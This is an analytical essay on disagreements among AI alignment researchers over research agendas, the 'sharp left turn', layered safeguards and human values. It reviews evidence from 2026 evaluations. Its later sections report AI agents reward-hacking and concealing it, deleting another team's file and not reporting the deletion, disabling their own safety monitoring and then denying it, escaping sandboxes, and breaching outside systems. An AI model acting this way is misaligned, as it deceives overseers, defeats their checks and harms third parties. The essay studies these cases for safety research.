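Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) caused a more direct disagreement. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted to train a "reporter" alongside an AI system to reveal what the system knows, for example that someone has tampered with the cameras its supervisors rely on. Soares raised three difficulties:

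- The system might gain its new abilities outside gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains both it and the reporter. Human technology similarly accumulated in culture rather than in genes.
- The system might develop concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. A brain-scanning tool that worked well on apes could be useless for abstract mathematics.
- A reporter that did keep up would have to become extremely capable itself, and its developers would then need some way to keep it honest.

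Christiano replied that Soares had not described any particular kind of thinking that would defeat the reporter. He listed four ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training. It might search internally for good strategies, patterns of thought might compete inside it as organisms do, it might reason about how to think better, or it might run new algorithms. He considered some of these real problems but none fatal. He explained that ARC's researchers write down specific ways an AI might think, look for cases where their method fails, and try to fix those cases. He had followed MIRI's work for years and still found the argument too vague to use in this way.

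John Wentworth, whose own plan Soares had praised, objected that this method fails if the hard part is making the problem concrete, because researchers will keep working on the parts they can already describe. Christiano answered with an example from cryptography. Defending against an attacker who secretly relays messages between two people does not make the whole internet secure, but engineers make progress by working on specific attacks like this one. A critic who tells them only that security is difficult does not help them. Wentworth called this a good reply and basically accepted it. Soares may still be right about ELK, but he had not given ARC a failure it could investigate.

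Soares liked natural abstractions best of the plans from outside his own institute. Wentworth hypothesizes that the structure of the world leads very different minds to form many of the same concepts. If this is true, and researchers understand why, they might be able to find a concept inside an unfamiliar AI and direct the AI towards it. Soares doubted the hypothesis but thought that success would solve a large part of the problem. However, he misdescribed Wentworth's work. His dialogue portrayed Wentworth as having mostly moved on to describing human values. Wentworth replied that this had only come up once in conversation with Yudkowsky, and that he was spending most of his time on how thinking systems represent abstractions.

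Soares also wanted more work on interpretability, but thought it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI would have to be built so that people could redirect it, and the tools would have to give people enough understanding to do so. He doubted all three and thought researchers were aiming for much easier targets, so he expected interpretability mainly to make some other solution more effective.

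Rohin Shah objected to another dialogue, in which an imaginary version of him and Richard Ngo planned to train the system carefully and "hope for the best". Shah described his plan as giving the people and tools that oversee training as much power as possible to detect problems in what the AI does and how it reasons. He agreed that this did little about a sharp left turn, but said he thought one was unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20% and wanted more research aimed at the possibility that alignment is hard.

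These replies show that the nine or more plans Soares classed as avoiding the problem include some from researchers who had a different purpose and others from researchers who rejected his prediction. Their reasons for not addressing the sharp left turn make little difference to the outcome if he is right about it, but several of the plans could work if he is wrong.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on

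Christiano wrote his essay partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which sets out in 43 numbered points why Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to kill everyone. In the last few points, he wrote that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thought another billion dollars would produce mostly noise because the field could not recognise real progress. He also doubted that money could buy the missing talent, since people who excel in fields with quick, clear feedback may do badly without it. He thought every plan he saw had an obvious and fatal flaw.

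Christiano accepted much of the complaint. He agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because researchers tend to choose whatever is easiest to work on and don't ask carefully enough which problems that work helps with. He thought few people were working effectively on the technical problems that mattered most for human survival. He also agreed that no existing plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision. Companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time.

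The two men drew very different conclusions from this. Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently capable misaligned system would leave nobody alive to try again. Christiano agreed, but argued that people could learn useful things before that point. For example, researchers could study small-scale models of alignment failures and work toward standards of interpretability that they could not yet meet.

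Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that some failures appear only in systems capable of carrying them out. For instance, an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to defeat its creators, so a test on a weaker system would be misleading. Christiano thought researchers could study such deception in advance. If they failed to prevent it, their other efforts would fail too, but if they succeeded, they could study the problems that deception would have hidden.

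Christiano also thought developers could keep training a system as its abilities grew, so they would not have to align a weak system and then hope that its alignment survived a huge leap in intelligence. In the discussion of a later essay, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one person argued that gradual improvement could still end in a jump. Developers might improve their systems steadily until one could do research on its own, then find it difficult to keep that system from becoming much more capable than humans. Plans that use such systems to defend against misaligned AI depend on developers being able to stop before that happens.

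Yudkowsky had written that a civilisation likely to survive would already have a plan. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky did not seem to know what successful plans look like in practice. He also thought that Yudkowsky often found a flaw in one version of a method and too quickly became pessimistic about the whole line of research, even though later researchers could choose a better version. Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down was weak evidence that such an AI was impossible, since very few people had tried.

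These objections weaken Yudkowsky's near-certainty more than they weaken his description of the field. Christiano listed 27 disagreements with him but accepted that many projects were making no progress on the key difficulties.

The discussion also revealed a reluctance to criticise in public. One commenter had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and was pleased to find that it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were waiting for Christiano to disagree first. If they were, the number of published objections was a poor measure of how many researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky.

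### Why would a whole field work on the wrong problem?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) tried to explain how so many people could end up working on the wrong problems. He compared them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection among researchers. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces some small, visible results. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something but can't easily see whether it will help humanity survive. Bob stays, and after enough such cases the field consists mostly of people like Bob.

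Wentworth suggested that something similar happens inside companies. The head of an AI company listens to two safety experts, one of whom believes that racing to build advanced AI is incompatible with safety. The other's views leave some room for racing, so the company adopts a simplified version of those views and keeps racing.

He also thought that people flinch away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors her method depends on. She wonders for a few seconds whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to start, and returns to an easier problem. She then tells herself that solving the easier problem is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

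Wentworth blamed recruitment through effective altruism student groups, which he thought brought in many people without enough technical background to make progress on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and he wanted them to have a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Wentworth's explanation has a gap, which he partly acknowledged. Selection favours easy problems whether or not they are the right ones, so the story of Alice and Bob cannot show that Bob's work is useless. Wentworth relied on earlier essays, including Soares's, to support that claim and said he would not repeat their arguments. The flinching story has a similar weakness, because Carol's belief that an easier version will help could be true or could be an excuse. An observer would have to examine the research to find out.

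The machine-learning researcher Leo Gao made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*. He recalled that some language researchers had insisted for years that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that building larger ones was no progress towards real understanding. Those researchers were wrong, even though the early networks looked unimpressive. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and it was unclear at the time whether it was a first step towards general AI or an amusing dead end.

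Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the most popular work was poor too. He proposed asking whether a result was general enough to remain useful once researchers had solved the rest of the problem. Gao suggested that interpretability might pass this test, and Wentworth largely agreed. He wrote that interpretability was plausibly on course to handle the core problems, if researchers had about ten times as much time as they seemed to have. This concession is important because interpretability is one of the largest research areas, and more people and money might help if its problem is slowness rather than irrelevance.

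Other commenters defended the work that Alice had abandoned and Bob had continued. One argued that the known theoretical objections to ELK and debate did not rule out a mixture of imperfect methods, and that researchers often give up at the first apparent obstacle. Another pointed out that theorists, whose work Wentworth favoured, rarely get reliable signs that they are making useful progress. Theorists can also spend years on the wrong problem, and may take longer to notice.

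Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth praised, replied with a parody. In it, a physicist-turned-alignment-researcher named John finds it easier to dismiss people's work than to understand it. A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the essay minus four points, saying Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer gave it plus four and found its accounts of selection and flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity.

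### Off track, but in which direction?

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, also thought the field was off track but believed the problem was solvable. His objections to existing work were almost the opposite of Wentworth's. He was very sceptical of "heuristic arguments", a mathematical approach to alignment that Christiano had by then turned to. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, so progress in aligning such systems would probably come the same way. He was enthusiastic about ARC's separate work on testing dangerous abilities, but saw it as a way to gain time rather than a technical solution.

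Wentworth and Aschenbrenner reach similar conclusions but favor different research. Wentworth would fund people with a strong theoretical background, and Aschenbrenner would expect more from experiments on current systems. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any particular agenda is a mistake.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares examined AI companies' plans, especially using AI to solve alignment. They distinguished a modest version, in which AI systems help people understand other AI systems, from an ambitious one, in which an AI solves alignment itself. They thought the modest version was inadequate because people can see that a system is dangerous without knowing how to make it safe. They argued that the ambitious version requires an AI so capable that its developers would already need a reason to trust it.

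Christiano had answered a similar argument in 2022. He expected AI systems to suggest ideas, find flaws and propose corrections well before they became catastrophically dangerous. By the time they could double the speed of AI research, he thought, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He added that in nearly every field, checking a solution is much easier than producing one.

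Alignment research may be hard to check in the cases that matter most. People can check a proof or run an experiment on an existing system, but they cannot safely test whether a method works on an AI that could defeat them. The companies' plans therefore need AI systems that are useful before they are too dangerous, and results that people can check without relying on those systems' judgment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, criticised another of the book's central arguments, that training will give AI systems strange, inhuman motives that will be fatal once the systems are powerful. In his view, people need enough control over AI systems' motives and abilities to use the systems' labour safely. If that is possible, researchers could make progress without first giving an AI a complete set of human values.

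### Does an agenda have to work alone?

Soares, Yudkowsky and Wentworth apply much the same standard. An agenda counts only if its success would address the hardest step without relying on another idea to do so. It does not have to solve the whole problem. Soares, for example, praised natural abstractions for attacking one large part of it. But work that only makes another solution more effective does not meet the standard.

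This standard is reasonable if every step is necessary. Suppose a safe outcome requires three steps, and researchers have a 90% chance of completing each of the first two but no chance of completing the third. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, and raising the chances of the first two wouldn't change that.

Many of the people Soares criticised see their methods as layers of protection instead. A disaster then happens only if every layer fails, so an imperfect method can be valuable. Christiano argued that hopes for alignment can be alternatives to each other, and that much of humanity's chance may come from situations where the problem is easier than in the cases he studies.

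How much protection layered safeguards provide depends on how often they miss the same dangerous actions. For example, an AI developer might use three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. One trains the AI to refuse such actions, one monitors what it does, and one looks for warning signs inside the network. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a dangerous action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. If they always miss the same actions, the chance is still 10%, so the second and third safeguards add nothing.

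Real safeguards would probably fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that some dangerous actions get past all three safeguards, and that the safeguards fail independently on the rest. Each safeguard still misses 10% of all dangerous actions.

| Actions that defeat all three at once | Chance that all three miss a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | About 1.1% |
| 5% | About 5.0% |
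| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance that all the safeguards fail together makes the combined system about ten times as likely to fail as it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance of failure only from about 1.07% to 1.01%.

A sharp left turn would expose a shared weakness of this kind. A sudden, large gain in capability might lead an AI to abandon the behaviour it had learned, deceive its monitors and think in concepts that the interpretability tools could not recognise. Soares's argument is compatible with each method working in ordinary use, but it requires them to fail together in the situation where people need them most.

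In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which such techniques can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. This is a more useful test of a combination of methods than asking whether each could succeed alone. Defenders of partial methods need more than a long list of methods; they need evidence that the methods fail for different reasons.

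Overlap between safeguards' failures also affects which research looks valuable. If three safeguards always miss the same 10% of dangerous actions, a fourth that misses exactly those actions adds no protection, however well it performs by itself. A much weaker safeguard that misses half of all dangerous actions, but independently of the others, would cut the share that gets past all of them from 10% to 5%. A reviewer who rated each agenda separately would probably prefer the stronger safeguard, even though the weaker one would add more protection.

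Soares accepted a version of this reasoning for research itself. He wrote that a hundred fairly independent agendas, pursued by two hundred people, might make him think the odds were favourable even if he doubted each one. If each had an independent 1% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If they all depended on the same assumption, it could be as low as 1%. But he was counting only agendas that would address the hard part if they succeeded, and he thought the field had very few of those.

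Nobody knows the failure rates for AI systems much more capable than today's, and tests on current systems could make safeguards look more independent than they are. Accidents may expose different weaknesses at random, but an AI trying to get past the safeguards would look for actions that all of them miss. Even if such actions made up only 1% of ordinary tests, they could make up nearly all of that AI's attempts.

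## What has happened since to the claims behind the pessimistic verdicts?

The pessimistic assessments rest on claims about how AI systems will behave, and AI has changed enough since 2022 that some of them can now be checked. The table covers five of these claims.

| Claim | Verdict for systems up to December 2026 | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment will not keep up as abilities generalise | Mostly contradicted on ordinary tasks, partly borne out in unfamiliar situations | Whether alignment survives a sudden, large gain in ability |
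| Models will deceive their overseers | Borne out for unreported cheating, with little sign of long-term plotting | Whether a model would behave well only until it could win |
| AI that can help with alignment will already be dangerous | Contradicted for modest help | Whether AI can safely solve the hard part |
| Specifying human values is a major obstacle | Contradicted for judgments about as good as an ordinary person's | Whether a very capable AI could safely pursue values specified this way |
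| Laboratories will have no adequate plan | Largely borne out | Whether their present methods will turn out to be enough |

### Why today's models may prove little

Soares did not expect language models to give much warning of a sharp left turn. Some people had told him they would change their minds if it proved strangely hard to teach models to answer ethical questions. Soares replied, "No, my model does not predict that". He thought a model could learn to answer such questions as easily as it learns to explain jokes.

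If he is right, good behaviour by current models is not evidence against his hypothesis. By the same reasoning, bad behaviour supports it only if the hypothesis makes that behaviour more likely than rival hypotheses do.

Suppose someone puts the probability of a sharp left turn at 20%, roughly Ngo's estimate. If today's models were 90% likely to behave well whether or not a turn is coming, seeing them behave well would leave the estimate at 20%. If they were only 60% likely to behave well when a turn is coming, and 90% likely otherwise, the estimate would fall to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14%.

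In 2022, Yudkowsky gave a rough argument for expecting many alignment problems to appear late. If deception of developers arises about midway through the natural order of these problems, then about half of them will first appear after models have started to deceive. Researchers can try to produce those problems earlier in the laboratory, but they have to guess correctly what the problems are.

A critic can therefore reasonably answer that current models are too weak to test a claim, provided the critic can say how capable a model would have to be. The claim becomes unfalsifiable if that threshold rises every time a stronger model behaves well. Soares came close to this, since he could not name in advance the levels of ability that would change his mind. A critic could avoid the problem by writing down a specific prediction, for example that the first model to complete a month-long research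 project unaided will resist shutdown in some tests.

### Does alignment keep up with ability?

Yudkowsky's version of the first claim was "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that capabilities and alignment had so far improved together. He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour.

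Barak works on alignment at OpenAI, so he knows the methods well but also has an interest in their success. He called the essay an overview of his intuitions, and its graphs are "fake" because they illustrate those intuitions instead of plotting data.

The security startup Gray Swan has since published measurements that partly support him. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking (cheating to complete a task or get a good score). According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

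The table combines figures from Gray Swan with figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
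| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also lead an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* These two models are among those that cheat least, which would not be expected if greater capability by itself made alignment fail. The large differences between companies suggest that training methods matter more than capability.

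The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in July. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system while staying within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. A Chinese report on the study, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI found no clear trend in cheating rates as capability increased.

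A low average can hide a serious weakness. If an agent cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average cheating rate would be 0.8%. The result is also weak evidence about situations outside the test.

Group work is one such situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Vaid told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

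Catching the cheat helped much less than one would hope. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

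This is a small-scale version of what Soares feared. The agents could still do the work in the new setting, but their usual reluctance to cheat largely disappeared. An Anthropic study from August 2026, which InternetUA also describes, found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Bad habits can generalise widely, and neither study shows that good habits generalise as well. However, neither study involved a sudden gain in ability, so they don't test the sharp left turn.

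Barak, too, wrote that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes of more capable systems, and that dishonesty, reward hacking and resistance to deliberate attacks remained unsolved. A falling rate of cheating may not be enough. If the rate drops from 10% to 1% while the number of tasks grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of cases of cheating rises from 100 to 1,000.

For existing models, the prediction that alignment will fall behind looks mostly wrong if it refers to how often models misbehave on familiar tasks, but more plausible if it refers to unfamiliar settings or to the total harm that misbehaviour could cause.

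### Do models deceive the people overseeing them?

Yudkowsky warned that "you can't rely on behavioral inspection" to learn facts that an AI might want to hide. Strong evidence now supports a modest version of this claim.

When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either, because they often did not discuss it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which determines how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated. Models also sometimes discussed the rules and then broke them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out,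 while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

In one case, AISI's setup error made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside formal tests. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News described two more recent cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence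 but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases don't establish how often such behaviour happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents completed without trouble.

Yudkowsky also warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers penalise a model whenever they see a bad thought, they train it partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have thoughts they cannot detect.

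*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

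This is the clearest success among the predictions considered here, because Yudkowsky named both the cause and the effect. It also matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, which depends on developers leaving the written reasoning alone. Google's accident shows that a company can break this condition unintentionally.

The evidence for deliberate, long-term deception is much weaker. AISI uses "cheating" without assuming that a model intends to deceive, and notes that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Barak wrote that developers had not seen very significant scheming or collusion, so they can use some models to monitor others. He considered this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far.

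Barak also explained why the good news could stop being informative. Models already know a lot about their own situation, so if they started to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment. A model that waits until it can defeat its developers would pass the same tests as an honest one. Treating every passed test as a sign of successful scheming makes the claim that models are scheming unfalsifiable. Researchers could test that claim without relying on good behaviour by looking for hidden plans inside a model, or by training a model to scheme and checking whether their methods detect it.

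### Can AI help with alignment before it becomes dangerous?

Yudkowsky claimed that "There are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything powerful enough to stop other people from building a dangerous one. In a LessWrong comment, he also objected to a plan to have AI systems "do our AI alignment homework", because people would first have to be able to trust the work.

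AI systems are now useful in at least some kinds of research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt at each problem. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

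Epoch AI set a harder task and got a much worse result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one humans had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. These models had not seen that method, and they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully solve the task.

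The two results are compatible, because choosing the next experiment for a given problem is easier than inventing a new method. Other evidence from November is also mixed. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. But when Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

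Systems of this generation are dangerous in some ways. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Both were serious security failures, but neither came close to showing an ability to kill everyone, which is what Yudkowsky meant by danger.

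There is therefore a period in which AI can help with research without being lethal, as Christiano expected in 2022. Most of this evidence concerns AI research in general. It would support the laboratories' plans more directly if the same systems had made progress on the problems Soares considers hard.

In the Epoch AI experiment, the models' write-ups also overstated what the models had achieved. Owen and Bye could tell because they had a human result for comparison. Alignment researchers have no such result for a method meant to control systems far beyond human ability, so if an AI overstated the method's safety, they would have to find the mistake themselves.

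Barak rejected the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expected progress to take many rounds of experiments, in which AI would help but would not be "a magic bullet". He also thought people could not wait for AI to solve alignment, because companies would meanwhile keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including research to make it more capable. His view is closer to the modest plan that Yudkowsky and Soares considered inadequate than to the ambitious one they considered too dangerous.

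### The argument over human values

MIRI's older writings often describe how hard it is to tell a machine what people want. In one essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional portrayal of AI. A year earlier he had written, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

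Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 was evidence against this part of the case. He distinguished three achievements:

- An AI understands human values if it knows what people want, even if it lies about this or stays silent.
- People have specified human values if they have a function they can consult to find out how good any outcome is.
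- An AI cares about human values if it actually tries to achieve them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and he did not argue that GPT-4 cared about them. His claim concerned the second achievement. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant instead of what they literally said. He thought people would soon be able to use a model as a function for judging whether an outcome was good, roughly as reliably as an ordinary person could.

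The people he was criticising thought he had misread them. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been concerned with what an AI prefers, which is different from what it can predict. Soares pointed to the abstract of his earlier paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said he did not think MIRI had ever considered a readable value function an important part of the problem. Bensinger had acknowledged elsewhere that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

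Barnett answered with a page he attributed to Yudkowsky. According to the page, a function that took a physical description of the universe and returned people's true values would probably solve "the whole problem". This shows that someone at MIRI once thought such a function was very important. But that function had to return true value "in all its glory", which is a higher standard than Barnett's.

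A commenter noticed that Barnett and MIRI were using different definitions of human values. Barnett meant what people say when asked about their values and choices, which GPT-4 could supply, as could a random passer-by. MIRI meant something closer to what people would want after learning much more and thinking for much longer.

Another commenter argued that even a good set of answers is only a stand-in for human values, because the model learned to give answers that people approve of. A powerful AI trying to maximise the approved answers might find terrible outcomes that score well. This objection doesn't depend on what MIRI wrote in 2016, and success with ordinary questions doesn't refute it.

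The alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged the distinction between predicting values and having them. He argued that developers can change how models behave, for instance by making them flatter users less, and that this is evidence of some control over the models' motivations. Someone else doubted that current models have anything that deserves to be called motivations. If they don't, their behaviour, good or bad, is weak evidence about the motives of a future system that does have them.

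Carlsmith later argued, more narrowly, that the way companies train models weakens the assumption that an AI's concepts will be completely alien when developers start shaping its goals. Developers first train models on a vast amount of human writing, so models have to learn early on what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "harmlessness", although knowing what honesty means doesn't make a model honest.

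Barnett also predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space failed in a rather similar way. However, the best agents now rarely cheat in such tests, and AISI's examples include models that recognised a rule and broke it anyway. In those cases, the problem is getting the model to act on what it knows, which is what MIRI says it was worried about.

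Barnett was right that MIRI's writers once presented specifying values as hard and that language models made a human-level version of it much easier, but as his critics correctly replied, this leaves open whether a very capable AI would act on those values. Soares did name something he expected the next models to fail at. If a model were trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, he did not think it would suggest that they work out what people would want after more thought. He considered this only loosely related to the ability in question, but predictions like this could move the argument forward.

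Voters in LessWrong's annual review ranked Soares's essay on the various plans highly, but a single ranking doesn't show which of the essay's claims they believed.

A year after publishing his post, Barnett wrote that he had not changed his mind, but that careless wording had made the post easy to misread. In a review, Seth Herd called it extremely important but "not well executed", and thought its confrontational tone had probably kept the discussion from making progress. Herd worried that if alignment researchers stay divided without knowing why, their public statements will nearly cancel each other out.

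A third reviewer thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, and that many replies to Barnett were defensive because people forget their own earlier beliefs. Another was annoyed by authors who reinterpret their old essays, and thought that someone who has just read those essays knows what they say better than someone who read them in 2008, even if the earlier reader wrote them.

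### Do the laboratories have a plan?

Since Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that he saw no workable plan, AI companies have published a great deal about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on safeguards and on whether the model could help improve AI itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring, AI control and testing by outside organisations.

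These documents usefully describe how a company decides whether a particular model is safe enough to release, but Yudkowsky was asking how anyone would align a system that could defeat its developers. Arb Research listed OpenAI's public alignment plan as "None" in 2025, and in October 2026 METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Barak, who is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, wrote that current methods are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

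Critics and supporters can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the companies' plans are adequate. If alignment continues to improve gradually and models do not scheme, developers may be able to find and fix problems as they appear, and a detailed plan for superintelligence would be less urgent. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, that approach will fail when it matters most. The claim that the plans are inadequate therefore depends heavily on the claim about a sharp left turn and is not separate evidence for pessimism.

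Barak was most pessimistic about governments and other institutions outside the laboratories, which he thought were unprepared for AI and showed no signs of getting ready. He thought this was perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development. He still opposed a pause, because he did not think it was practical and was not confident that governments would use the extra time well.

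## What did critiques of single organisations judge, and were they right?

Critics of single organisations make many claims about a group's staff, budget or published plans. These claims can often be checked within a year or two, whereas nobody can yet test how alignment would fare in an AI far more capable than today's. Critics also write about things that outsiders can hardly check, such as how managers treat their staff or what a chief executive tells investors in private.

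The most detailed critiques of single organisations came from the anonymous group Omega, which in 2023 published long assessments of Redwood Research, a non-profit in California, and Conjecture, a company in London.

### Who was behind the Omega critiques

Omega chose to review groups that did technical AI safety research, received more than $10 million a year and had faced little outside evaluation. It left out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticised them. Omega mainly wanted to help people looking for jobs in the field. Newcomers tend to apply to organisations they have heard of, and an organisation can become well known through its funding and press coverage without doing good research. Experienced researchers often knew about the problems but discussed them in private.

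The two main authors described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They thought signing their names would harm them professionally, and they warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Omega estimated that the Redwood critique had taken at least 50 hours to write, and later said in *Omega's Shortform* that the Conjecture critique had taken many weekends.

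Neither organisation clearly exceeded the $10 million threshold. Redwood had received just over $21 million in about two years, and a third of that paid for an office that other groups also used. Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million in 2022. The rule did keep Omega from publishing long critiques of small teams, which would have had to spend a much larger share of their time responding.

### The case against Redwood

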